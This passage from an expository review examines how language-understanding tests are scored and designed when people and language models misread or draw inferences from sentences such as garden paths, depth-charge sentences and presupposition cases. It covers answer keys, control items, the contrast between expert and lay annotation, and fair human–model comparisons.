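The same answers put GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4o by the literal standard and behind it by the other two. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer would hardly affect the ranking, since its literal score fell by only one point.

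GPT-4o's majority score of 68% is an estimate, because the figures are averages over 40 items. The human rate of 28% could mean that about three in ten people gave the literal answer to each item, or that everyone gave it to 11 items and nobody gave it to the other 29. In the second, extreme case, the majority answer would be the literal one for 11 items. GPT-4o's majority score could then be anywhere from about 40% to 95%, and GPT-5's from about 10% to 45%, depending on which items each model took literally. GPT-4o would almost certainly still score higher than GPT-5.

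Amouyal and colleagues also counted late human answers as wrong, and they don't report how many there were. "No" would still be the more common answer unless people ran out of time on at least 44% of trials, which is unlikely because they rarely missed simple questions under the same time limit. But the share of people who actually chose "no" must be somewhat below 72%, so the distances are approximate too.

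Another problem is that Llama-1B, a very small model, scores nearly as high as GPT-5 by the literal standard. The answer key for the published depth-charge example is "yes", so a model that tends to answer "yes" gets points without understanding the sentence. Llama-1B scored only 30% to 35% on the garden-path sentences, where the right answer is "no", which suggests that it has this tendency. GPT-5 got every interference question right, including the published one with the answer "no", so a general preference for "yes" can't explain its score.

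Llama-11B-Instruct looks almost as human-like as GPT-4o if distance is the only measure. But the two models differ on the control sentences, such as "Every head injury is severe enough to be ignored", which have the same odd message without the pile of negatives. GPT-4o's score rose from 32% to 78% on the controls, while Llama-11B-Instruct's rose only from 33% to 34%. GPT-4o is more like people in this respect, since the negatives make a large difference to them too.

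### When theory and people disagree on every item

For one kind of inference, the expert and majority standards give opposite answers throughout a test. Most people who read "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" conclude that Theo has a wife. Leading theories of meaning predict only the weaker conclusion that Theo has a wife if he hates sonnets. Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem.

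*Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) turns the problem into a natural language inference test. The sentence about sonnets is the premise and "Theo has a wife" is the hypothesis. The human label is entailment, and the theoretical label is neutral. On the 900 original items, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two older models already trained on the inference task, scored 100% against the human labels and 0% against the theoretical ones.

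All 900 items have the same pair of labels, so a program that answered "entailment" to everything would get the same scores and also appear to match human understanding perfectly. Azin and colleagues tested for something like this by changing the premise so that the hypothesis no longer followed. For example, "If Matt is a scuba diver, John's friend will bring her wetsuit" gives no reason to think that Matt has a wetsuit. This item is neutral under both standards, but without further training the models labelled only 24% to 52% of the changed items neutral.

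The changed items are more informative than the original ones because a wrong answer to them is wrong by either standard. The original items show which label a model prefers, but not whether it understood the sentence.

The theoretical labels may also be an unfair answer key. Many theorists accept that people conclude that Theo has a wife, and explain this by an extra step in which listeners adjust what they take for granted. A "neutral" label therefore records what one part of a theory predicts, not an expert's view of how a reader should respond. Azin and colleagues say that they use the contrast to study models and aren't claiming that the theories are inadequate.

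Two other models, LLaMA and Gemma, received written instructions to judge whether the hypothesis must be true if the premise is true. That wording favors the strict answer. A model that replied "neutral" might have been following the instructions, but scoring against the human labels would have marked it wrong.

### Different uses need different standards

In *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, Sugawara and Tsugita (2023) argue that no test can define understanding once and for all. A good score is evidence that, under certain conditions, a system understands language well enough for the purposes of the people who rely on the test. Those people have to agree on what they want the system to do and which behaviour would show that it can.

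This view could let researchers choose whichever standard makes their model look best. Sugawara and Tsugita also worry that too much freedom makes results unreliable, and they offer a checklist of 16 questions for justifying each step from designing a test to using its scores. In the depth-charge example, someone who picked the standard after seeing the answers could make either GPT-5 or GPT-4o come out ahead. Researchers should choose the standard and give their reason for it before they see the answers.

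An assistant usually needs to recover what its user meant. Someone who writes "no head injury is too trivial to be ignored" probably wants every injury checked, and an assistant that drew the opposite conclusion could do harm. If the user asks the assistant to proofread a safety leaflet containing that sentence, the literal standard matters too, because the assistant should notice that the sentence is misleading. An assistant's inability to see the literal meaning doesn't help the user in either case.

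A model of human reading, by contrast, should misread the sentence as often as people do, for the same reason, and slow down where they do. A simulated person, such as a stand-in for a participant in a survey or experiment, should also make human errors and be consistent from one answer to the next. The distributional standard suits both uses, though a researcher who studies reading will want evidence about the process as well as the answers.

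One model might serve all these purposes if it could switch between them on request. Current evidence suggests this is difficult, because training that makes a model more useful can make it worse at predicting what people do.

### Models for people and models of people

Developers usually train a base model further to give responses people approve of, and researchers call the result an aligned model. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their aligned versions to see which predicted human behaviour better.

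The behaviour consisted of 10,050 decisions people made in games with several rounds, including bargaining over money and deciding whether to trust a seller. For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history of the game and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice, such as "accept" or "reject". They measured how well those probabilities correlated with what the players did.

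The base model did better in 213 comparisons and the aligned model in 22. Differences in the prompt don't fully explain this gap, because base models still won about five times as often when both versions received the same plain text. On two of the games, base models won 105 comparisons to 3 with a prompt to predict what a human would do.

Aligned models did better than base models in simpler situations, winning 57 to 14 on one-round games and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. Within the bargaining game, aligned models won 61 to 32 on the first round, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

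Shapira and colleagues explain this by distinguishing norms for behaviour from descriptions of it. In the one-round games, people's choices were fairly close to the standard solution from game theory (a correlation of 0.62), and aligned models were closer to that solution than base models. Over several rounds, people retaliate, return favours and act on the other player's reputation. Alignment training favours behaviour that people approve of, so it may make a model worse at predicting what people do when annoyed. They conclude that a developer has to choose between a model that represents human behaviour and one meant for people to use.

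The count of 213 to 22 overstates the independent evidence. The same pair of models could appear in up to four comparisons, one for each type of game, and 97 of the 235 comparisons involved models from the Qwen family. But base models won more often in each of the seven largest families, and their advantage grew with model size.

The result may not apply to misread sentences. The seven-structure study includes eight pairs of Llama and Gemma models, each with a base version and a version given instruction training, which is a form of alignment. On depth-charge sentences, the instruction-trained version was closer to the human average in five pairs and the base version in two, with one tie. On garden-path sentences, the base version was closer in five pairs and the instruction-trained version in three. These differences are small and mixed, and base models show no sign of the large advantage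 they had in the games.

### Better prediction and worse reading times

Reading times are more direct evidence that the purposes conflict. Until about 2022, the better a model predicted the next word, the better its surprisals matched reading times. Oh and Linzen describe how this relationship then reversed for newer and more powerful models.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reversal in five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models, on two sets of reading times. Within each family, the better a model predicted text, the worse its surprisal fitted the human data. Larger models especially underestimated the time people spend on names, and they overestimated the time spent on words such as modals and conjunctions.

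A possible explanation is that large models predict some names better than readers can. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model assigns a high probability to "Tupelo", but many readers don't know where he was born. Oh and Linzen estimate that an English-speaking child hears or reads at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion. They regard this superhuman knowledge as harmless or even desirable in many applications, but it is a defect in a model of a human reader, because the model assigns a high probability to words that surprise the reader.

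*Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) later reported the same pattern for brain scans. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) offers a different explanation, that reading times mainly follow simple n-gram statistics, which record how often words occur and which words tend to follow one another. Large models learn much more complicated patterns and so move away from these statistics.

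Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, then found that the effect of model size depends on what people are reading. They trained five Chinese models of different sizes on the same text and compared them with three eye-tracking datasets. The table shows how much each model's surprisal improved predictions of total reading time over those based on word length and frequency. The datasets differ in size, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

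| Text | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models predicted reading times better for the novel, but mostly worse for the news reports and encyclopedia-style passages. For the latter two, versions of the models whose surprisal stayed closer to n-gram statistics also predicted reading times better, as the n-gram explanation would suggest. The novel fits that explanation less well. It may contain fewer of the names and facts that large models have learned but readers don't know, though the study doesn't test this. All five models are small by current standards, and the gains for the novel had nearly stopped by 1.4 billion parameters, so a decline could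 still appear in larger models.

If the n-gram explanation is right even for some texts, a model chosen because it predicts reading speed may be unable to answer the questions that people answer about the same sentences. N-gram models usually use no more than the four preceding words, so they can't represent who chased whom in a sentence with several nested clauses. Modeling human reading may therefore require two models, one for reading speed and one for comprehension.

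## Writing items and an answer key that separate error from inference

After choosing a standard, a test-builder has to write questions that people and models can answer by it. "Did the man hunt the deer?" does this badly. Someone who answers "yes" may have misread the sentence, or may have read it correctly and guessed what was probably happening, and both lose the point. Five steps help to tell these respondents apart:

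1. State the standard in the question, so that respondents know whether to report what the sentence says or what is probably true.
2. Offer "cannot tell" as an answer wherever a careful reader could fairly choose it.
3. Ask the same question about a control sentence.
4. Have experts and untrained people answer separately.
5. Ask people why they chose their answers.

### What it means for a conclusion to follow

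Natural language inference tests ask whether one sentence follows from another, and researchers disagreed early on about what "follows" should mean. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) quotes an influential definition by Ido Dagan and colleagues, under which a hypothesis h follows from a premise p if "typically, a human reading p would infer that h is most likely true", given ordinary knowledge of language and the world. By that definition, "The man hunted the deer" may well follow from the sentence about the deer, because most people infer it.

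The linguists Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected to this looseness in 2005. They wanted test-builders to distinguish what a text commits its writer to, what it merely suggests, and what readers add from their knowledge of the world. They also argued that some items in an early inference test fitted none of these categories.

The computer scientist Christopher Manning defended the looser task in *Robust Textual Inference* (2006), describing it as drawing conclusions from a text as a human would, using whatever common sense that takes. The practical case for this is strong. If a customer complains that a music player skips during playback, the company's software should conclude that the customer has set the player up, although the complaint doesn't say so.

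According to Jeretič and colleagues, most later tests adopted the looser definition, mainly because it lets untrained people write and label the items. It suits software that reads customers' messages, but it has a serious drawback for a test of characteristic errors, because a wrong conclusion counts as correct if most people draw it.

### Stating the standard in the question

Whether an inference from "some" counts as an error depends on how the test defines a correct answer. Someone who hears "Jo ate some of the cake" usually concludes that Jo left some, because a speaker who knew that Jo had eaten it all would have said so. But the speaker can add "In fact, Jo ate all of it" without contradiction, so "some" doesn't strictly rule out "all".

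Jeretič and colleagues built a test called IMPPRES, with about 25,500 sentence pairs, that covers this inference and others like it. It has two answer keys for "some" and similar words, one for the logical reading and one for the everyday reading. The cake sentences illustrate the labels:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Logical key | Everyday key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo ate some of the cake. | Jo didn't eat all of the cake. | Neutral | Entailment |
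| Jo ate some of the cake. | Jo ate all of the cake. | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Jo ate all of the cake. | Jo ate some of the cake. | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Jo ate all of the cake. | Jo ate none of the cake. | Contradiction | Contradiction |

Each set in this part of the test contains 12 pairs. The two keys give different answers for six of them and the same answer for the other six, which serve as controls. A respondent who always reads "some" logically gets all 12 right by the logical key but only six by the everyday key. The scores are reversed for someone who always reads it in the everyday way.

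After training on MNLI, BERT reliably treated "some" as implying "not all", although MNLI contains hardly any examples of that inference. Whether this counts as correct depends on whether the answer key follows literal meaning or what speakers usually imply. BERT also treated "or" and "and" as if they meant the same thing, which is a mistake under either key.

A test-builder can make the intended reading clear by asking "Must it be true that Jo left some of the cake?" for the logical reading or "Would you expect that Jo left some of the cake?" for the everyday one.

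A recent experiment with pictures shows how strongly such wording can affect the answers. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) showed two Claude models new drawings of 25 classic illusions, such as two equal lines that look unequal. Asked which line is actually longer, or the equivalent for other illusions, the models gave the illusion answer in 0.4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model and whether it could reason first. Asked which line looks longer, they gave it in 71% to 89% of cases, even though the prompt had just said the lines were equal. The illusion answer is wrong for the first question but reasonable for the second. Watanabe tested no people, so the experiment can't show whether the models resemble human viewers.

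The head injury sentence allows a similar pair of questions: "What do the words strictly say about ignoring head injuries?" and "What did the writer want to say?" A respondent who can answer both has understood more than a respondent who can answer only one.

Instructions can also describe the speaker. In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences like the one about Theo's wife. They gave 120 people and four models the same instructions, which were to assume that the speaker was honest, reliable and cooperative, and then to rate from 0 to 7 how likely a statement was to be true. For example, after "If Daniel drinks tea, he will make tea for his sister", they rated how likely it was that Daniel has a sister. Because they answered on a scale, they didn't have to decide whether "likely" was enough for a "yes". A test with depth-charge sentences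 could likewise tell respondents how careful the writer is.

### When "cannot tell" is a fair answer

The accurate answer to the question about the deer is "not necessarily", so careful readers who can only choose yes or no have to give an answer they don't believe. Adding "not necessarily" as a third option removes the problem.

Without a "cannot tell" option, respondents have to know that "no" also covers whatever the sentence leaves open. In their study of seven structures, Amouyal and colleagues gave the models worked examples that follow this convention. One example pairs the sentence "The professor that emailed Matt was stuck on a case" with the question "Did Matt email the professor?" and the answer "no", although Matt could have written back. A model can pick up the convention from a few such examples, but it would not need to if the question included "cannot tell".

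The third option, "cannot tell", does not suit every item. After "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", the accurate answer to "Did the boy wash the dog?" is "no", and "cannot tell" would attract readers who were partly aware that they had misread the sentence. If a test offers the option on every item for uniformity, it needs enough items with a definite "yes" or "no" answer that a respondent who always chooses "cannot tell" gets a low score.

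Some questions are better answered on a scale. Ying and colleagues had people drag a slider from 0 to 100 for each possible answer and then rate their confidence on a second scale. The confidence rating helps because a slider in the middle can mean either "moderately supportive" or "no idea". The remark about the quotations and "her art" got an average supportiveness rating of 69 out of 100, although the published key lists it as unsupportive.

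### Checking the deer sentence against its control

The control for "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" is "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". It describes the same events and contains no garden path. If the garden path causes the wrong answers, people should give far fewer of them on the control.

In the seven-structure study by Amouyal and colleagues, people made slightly fewer errors when the garden path was removed, scoring 13.3% on the garden paths and 19.1% on the controls. Removing it didn't help GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, which scored 32% on the garden paths and 27% on the controls.

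Other items show why, such as "While the cowboy rode the horse sweated profusely", whose control is "The horse sweated profusely while the cowboy rode". Another control is "The van bumped the curb while Kendra parked". Most readers would reasonably conclude that the cowboy was riding the horse and that Kendra was parking the van. A key with "no" as the answer to questions about these conclusions marks those readers wrong.

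A rough calculation shows how many people the garden path might have misled. Suppose that everyone it misleads answers "yes", and that everyone else answers as people do on the control. If m is the share of people misled, and e is the share of wrong answers on each version, then

e(test) = m + (1 − m) × e(control)

and therefore

m = (e(test) − e(control)) / (1 − e(control))

For the hunting sentences, m is (0.867 − 0.809) / (1 − 0.809), or about 0.30. So perhaps 30% of people misread the sentence, while 87% gave the answer scored as wrong. On this estimate, about two thirds of those answers came from people who had read the sentence correctly. The 30% is uncertain, because the difference between the two versions fell just short of statistical significance.

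The table applies the same formula to two other kinds of garden path. The figures for "dressed" come from Christianson and colleagues' experiment with 16 students, so this estimate is also rough.

| Sentence | Respondent | Wrong on the test sentence | Wrong on the control | Estimated share misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | People | 86.7% | 80.9% | 30% |
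| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | GPT-5 (low reasoning) | 68% | 73% | None detected |
| While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed. | People | 65.6% | 12.5% | 61% |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | GPT-5 (low reasoning) | 35% | 2% | 34% |

The chef sentence contains a reduced relative clause, in which "hired last month" is short for "who was hired last month". Readers may at first think the chef did the hiring. The control includes the missing words. GPT-5 scored 98% on such controls and 65% on the test sentences. The strict answer to "Did the chef hire someone?" is also "not necessarily", because a chef who got a job last month may have hired an assistant since. But nobody has a reason to guess that, and an answer key can use "no" for something the sentence leaves open as long as respondents aren't tempted to assume it is true.

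The check also casts doubt on another type of item. GPT-5 scored 45% on sentences like "The policeman saw the lights were off" and only 53% on controls like "The policeman saw that the lights were off". The controls can't lead anyone to a wrong analysis, so a score near 50% suggests that the question of whether the policeman saw the lights has no clear answer.

The original key can reasonably be defended. Amouyal and colleagues wanted to find out what makes these sentences hard, which required comparing versions. The same key applies to every version, so a difference between two scores can be informative even if both scores are too low. The garden path did have a clear effect with unlikely nouns and with verbs like "wash", and people's answers to the simple questions show that they were paying attention.

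That defence supports the comparisons but leaves the scores in doubt. People who read correctly and guess sensibly would also be expected to do better with an unlikely noun, since few would guess that the man was hunting the child.

The scores of o1-preview in that earlier study show how far a doubtful key can distort a result. For verbs like "wash", it scored 92% on garden paths and 99% on the reversed sentences, which have no garden path. For the plausible hunting sentences, it scored 68% and 44%, and its "mistakes" on the reversed ones were probably inferences. To measure recovery from garden paths, a test-builder would do better to use only verbs like "wash" and "dress".

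A control can also reveal answers that come from recognising a famous example. In Watanabe's experiment, the models gave the illusion answer for five of the 25 figures even without the elements that cause the illusion. For instance, they reported a triangle in at least 90% of cases where the drawing no longer suggested one. The sentence about head injuries is also famous, and a model may have read explanations of it, so there is good reason to include new sentences of the same form.

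### Separate answers from experts and untrained people

Published answer keys contain mistakes that any careful reader would catch. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) reports several in SuperGLUE, a widely used collection of language tests. One passage explains that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the key marks "true" as the answer to whether washing your hair with shower gel is bad. In another item, the key marks "Mass of the object" correct and "The object's mass" incorrect.

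Other disagreements between people and the answer key are harder to interpret. Ying and colleagues took 30 items from each of nine published tests, mostly about social and moral judgment, and collected 2,685 answers from 117 people. On average, 69.7% of the answers agreed with the published labels. Agreement was 88% for simple ethical questions, 73% for recognising irony and 68% for everyday social situations. It was only 45% for deciding whether a remark is supportive, below the 50% that guessing would produce.

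The average does not show how many labels are wrong. If 70% of people agreed with the key on every item, the majority would support every label. If everyone agreed with some labels and just under half agreed with the rest, the majority would reject about 60% of all the labels. Ying and colleagues chose these tests because they involve subjective judgments, so agreement may be higher on tests of grammar or literal meaning.

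A label may be correct even if most people reject it, since they may all be making the same error. Comparing untrained people with experts can help identify such errors, provided the test-builder keeps the two groups' answers separate. On the HANS inference test, a single human average would have hidden how much better linguists did than crowdworkers.

Experts and untrained people also need different instructions. Tedeschi and colleagues describe a distinction between prescriptive annotation, in which people apply a written rule, and descriptive annotation, in which they give their own view. Experts produce the key by applying the stated standard, while untrained people's natural answers would show where readers go wrong. Mixing the two kinds of annotation makes a disagreement impossible to interpret.

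| Experts | Untrained people | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the key | Mostly agree with the key | The item is straightforward | Keep it |
| Agree with the key | Often give the same other answer | A characteristic error, if they do well on the control | Keep it and label it as such |
| Disagree with one another | Disagree with one another | Ambiguity, or an unclear standard | Rewrite the question or score the item separately |
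| Agree on an answer that is not in the key | Mostly agree with the experts | The key is wrong | Correct the key |

Experts can disagree a great deal. Jeretič and colleagues asked three specialists, with a combined 17 years of training in the study of meaning, to look for certain kinds of suggested or assumed meaning in 200 pairs from MNLI. At least one specialist found such a meaning in 42% of the pairs, but two or more agreed on only 11 pairs. Classifying an inference is harder than deciding whether a conclusion follows, but the result still suggests that experts are more useful for sentences written to test one thing than for sentences that untrained people wrote freely.

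### Asking people why

Two people may both answer "yes" about the deer, and only their reasons show whether each misread the sentence or drew an inference. One may say that the sentence describes the man hunting the deer, which is a misreading, while the other may say that he was probably hunting it, which is an inference.

Tedeschi and colleagues recommend collecting explanations for every label, partly because people who must justify an answer pay more attention. This helps when building an answer key, but it can distort a measurement of ordinary reading, since people who expect to explain themselves may reread the sentence and correct a mistake they would otherwise have made. One solution is to ask for explanations only after the last answer, or to collect them from a separate group.

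People's reasons are also not always accurate, because someone who misread a sentence may find a good argument for their answer afterwards. A less direct method is to ask for a paraphrase. Amouyal and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which people often restated a garden-path sentence as "The boy washed the dog and the dog barked". This restatement shows the misreading, although a paraphrase can also include an inference.

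Amouyal and colleagues checked whether the models that had to split these sentences in two were more likely to split a sentence correctly when they gave a high probability to the right answer about it. The statistic they used, which is 0.5 if the two are unrelated and 1 if one predicts the other perfectly, averaged 0.70 across models. Wrong answers and wrong splits therefore tend to occur on the same sentences, but many wrong answers came without a wrong split. Some of the association may arise because both tasks are easier when the clauses are reversed.

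Reasons are less useful for judging models. Azin and colleagues had their four models explain each rating and used another model to check the explanations against a list of more than 50 yes-or-no questions. The models whose ratings came closest to people's often gave poor explanations, worse than those from models with less human-like ratings. The checks were imperfect. The judging model agreed with two linguistics students on 79% of the decisions they reviewed, while the students agreed with each other on 89%. A model's explanation also may not describe how it reached its answer. So a bad explanation is a reason to look more closely at a model's apparent resemblance to people, but it does not disprove that resemblance.

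### Discarding disputed items or keeping the disagreement

Some items will still divide people after all this. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) distinguish careless labels and unclear instructions from legitimate disagreement, such as whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of American English would say it doesn't, but some pedants and regulators have argued that it does. Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found about 20% of items in several inference tests to be significantly ambiguous.

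A test-builder can find the ambiguous items beforehand and discard them. The alternative is to keep them and allow for disagreement, either by asking models to predict how people's answers are spread or by accepting any answer that trustworthy people give.

Discarding disputed items is simple and works well for cases like burritos, but it handles characteristic errors badly, because a sentence that misleads half its readers looks just as disputed as one with two fair readings. Errors that most people make are even harder to catch, since the item may not look disputed at all. If nine people in ten misread a sentence the same way, the test-builder will see strong agreement and put the wrong answer in the key.

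Having several people label each item, which Bowman and Dahl suggest can largely solve the problem of mistaken labels, works for slips and for errors that only a minority makes. When most people make the error, extra labels make the majority vote more likely to be wrong. The table shows the chance that a majority vote produces the wrong label if each person independently makes the same error with the stated probability.

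| Share of people who make the error | 1 person | 5 people | 25 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 2% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 98% |

A key made this way lowers the score of a model that answers correctly. Suppose that 20 of the 100 items in a test mislead 70% of readers, and that 25 people label each item. About 20 of the answers in the key will be wrong, so a model that answers every item correctly will score about 80%, while a model that misreads those 20 items as people do will score nearly 100%. This is acceptable if the test is meant to measure resemblance to the majority, but many test-builders who use such keys present the score as a measure of understanding.

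Even with a good answer key from experts, a test-builder who keeps only the items that most people get right can lose the characteristic errors. Ten people answered the question about each of the 45 hunting sentences and gave about 60 right answers in all. A majority takes at least six right answers per item, so at most ten of the 45 sentences could be kept. Reduced relatives were the easiest of the seven structures for people, who scored 41.7% on them, but the filter would still remove at least 13 of the 40 sentences. People would do well on the remaining items, and the test would seem to show that they seldom misread such sentences. The filter makes sense for a test like *Humanity's First Exam*, whose builders were looking for tasks that people find easy.

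Keeping the spread of answers preserves the errors, but Bowman and Dahl note that it requires many more judgments. They estimate that collecting ten labels for each of 500,000 items would cost over a million dollars. Cost is a weaker objection for a small test of difficult sentences. At their estimate of 45 seconds per label and 15 dollars an hour, collecting 100 people's answers to each of 300 items would cost about 5,600 dollars, before fees.

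A more serious problem is that the spread alone doesn't show why people disagree. Four fifths of people answered "yes" about the deer even on the control sentences, where most of them were probably making an inference. Two thirds answered "yes" about Anna and the baby, and most of them had misread the sentence. Training or scoring a model on those percentages would treat inferences and misreadings alike. Test-builders who keep the spread therefore also need the results on the control sentences, the experts' answers and people's reasons. Tedeschi and colleagues recommend publishing each person's answers along with information about the participants, which would let other researchers apply a different standard later.

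Whether to discard an item should then depend on the experts and the control sentence, not on how many people got the item wrong. If experts who apply the stated standard can't agree on the answer, or if people do nearly as badly on the control, the item doesn't measure the intended error. By that rule, the hunting sentences need a new question or a "cannot tell" option. The chef sentences can stay if people do as well on their controls as GPT-5 did, even though most people get the test sentences wrong.

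## Testing people and models under comparable conditions

A comparison between people and models can be unfair even when the items are good and the answer key is sound. In the seven-structure study, people saw each word for half a second and couldn't go back, while the models had the whole sentence available when they answered. Two long disputes about whether language models know grammar also stem from differences in testing conditions. In both, the conclusion changed when researchers changed how they ran the test.

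### Why people get the benefit of the doubt

A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Listeners treat the mistake as a slip in performance, not a lack of competence. When a language model makes a comparable mistake, researchers more readily conclude that it never learned the rule.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, object to a double standard. Psychologists are cautious about interpreting both people's successes and their failures, because a student can pass an exam by cheating or fail from nerves despite being well prepared. Researchers who test models are almost always cautious only about successes. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that these researchers reasonably want to avoid attributing human abilities to machines too easily.

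The double standard is partly justified, because researchers have independent evidence that people know the rules they break. Ziv and colleagues point out that sentences with nested clauses get harder with each added clause, and that the difficulty also depends on whether the innermost noun is a pronoun. A limit on memory can explain both facts in a way that ignorance of the rule can't. Anyone who wants to excuse a model's failure should likewise show that the failure shrinks when they remove an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested.

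Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstacle:

- The task may demand something extra, as a direct question about grammar does when a researcher could read off probabilities instead.
- The model may have too little computation. One experimental model can refine its internal state many times before it answers. In a sentence about someone who had to get larger jars for home-made lamps, it had to decide what was "too big". After a few rounds it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".
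- Another process may interfere. A network trained on a type of addition can develop a general method and still get new sums wrong, until further training removes the answers it had memorised.

### Firestone's case for fair comparison

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows the idea of a "species-fair" test from psychologists who study infants and animals. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore measured where infants look, and found that infants stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface.

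A fair test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees don't have the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so the vocal tract was not the only obstacle.

Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons with machines fairer, all illustrated with image recognition.

| Method | What researchers did | What they found |
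|---|---|---|
| Give the machine a human limit | Added a model of the retina to several networks, then altered a picture of a cat until the networks called it a dog | People who saw the altered picture briefly also called it a dog |
| Give people a machine's limit | Asked people to label meaningless patterns using only labels available to the network | People chose the network's label more often than chance would predict |
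| Use different materials for each | Found the smallest recognisable patches of pictures separately for people and for networks | Networks' accuracy dropped suddenly below a certain patch size, as people's does |

The restricted labels resemble the yes-or-no question about the man and the deer.

This approach could be used to explain away any failure, since a determined researcher can always suggest another obstacle. But Firestone describes a failure that such obstacles don't account for. Nine networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find easy. Sharper or blurrier vision didn't explain the gap, and people and networks chose between the same two answers, so Firestone accepts that the difference is real.

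Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, criticises these comparisons for judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of human thought, a mistake he calls "anthropofabulation". In some studies, researchers tested children on a familiar caregiver's lap but chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with strangers. Someone who believes human reasoning needs no such support will hardly notice this difference in conditions.

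Buckner leaves language out of his argument, but his criticism applies to it too. A test-builder who assumed that people score close to 100% on the hunting sentences would hold models to a standard that people fall far short of.

A model's success can still be misleading after correcting for this bias. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, notes that a high score doesn't prove a model has an ability if a shortcut could have produced the same score.

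### Nested sentences, with and without practice

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the plural "keys" needs the verb "are", and nested between them, the singular "man" needs "holds". Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on sentences like this in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*. They compared the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms, so guessing would be correct half the time.

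Without "near the cabinets" in the sentence, the models almost never chose the wrong form of "holds", and the largest one was nearly perfect on both verbs. When those words were added, with "keys" and "cabinets" plural and "man" singular, all four models preferred the incorrect "hold" more than half the time. They still did better than chance on "are", which is further from its subject, so distance alone can't explain the failure. Scoring below chance on "holds" also means that something misled the models, probably the plural nouns on either side of "man".

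Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers, like an older type of network, fall short at processing nested structure. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people had scored above chance on sentences with such structure. But the people were tested in Italian and the models in English, and their preparation also differed.

Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2024 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. Millière recounts that Lampinen put several example sentences before each test sentence to stand in for the human training. With these examples, the model he used, Chinchilla, did better than people even in the hardest conditions, and it also did well on sentences with deeper nesting than people had seen. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that people seemed to perform near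 chance the first few times they saw the difficult structures, even after training.

| | Little or no practice with the hard sentences | More practice or examples |
|---|---|---|
| People | Near chance | Above chance |
| Models | GPT-2 below chance, GPT-3 no better than chance | Chinchilla better than people |

Lakretz and colleagues had compared people who had practised with models that had not. When both have had some preparation, the human advantage disappears.

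The two model results come from different models, so some of the improvement might be because Chinchilla is a better model. Size alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because GPT-3 is also far larger than GPT-2 and failed without examples. As with HANS, the examples probably showed the model what was expected rather than teaching it grammar. Writers sometimes make agreement errors in long sentences, but several correct nested sentences in a row are evidence of a careful writer.

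Lampinen's result therefore undermines the claim that transformers can't handle such sentences. But the weakness originally found still matters to anyone who uses a model without giving it examples, because under those conditions three added words took the model from almost no errors to mostly errors.

Hardt (2025), in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, suggests that a strong model might show what human grammar would allow if people had no memory limits. He tested four models on sentences such as "The teacher the student the driver hit saw is happy", which has two levels of nesting, one more than people can easily follow. Only GPT-4 was highly accurate at three or four levels, a result Hardt reports for when it received five examples.

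GPT-4's success is good evidence that a model can avoid a human limit. Calling that success "pure competence" is harder to justify, because plausibility affected even the newer models that Madhusudan and colleagues tested on deeply nested sentences.

### Asking for a judgement or reading off probabilities

The second dispute began when Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models and 80 people whether sentences were grammatically correct. The sentences covered eight grammatical phenomena. The models did only slightly better than chance, with two versions of GPT-3 scoring 59% and 56%. The models tended to say "yes" whether or not a sentence was correct, and they often changed their answer when asked about the same sentence again. People were more accurate and more consistent.

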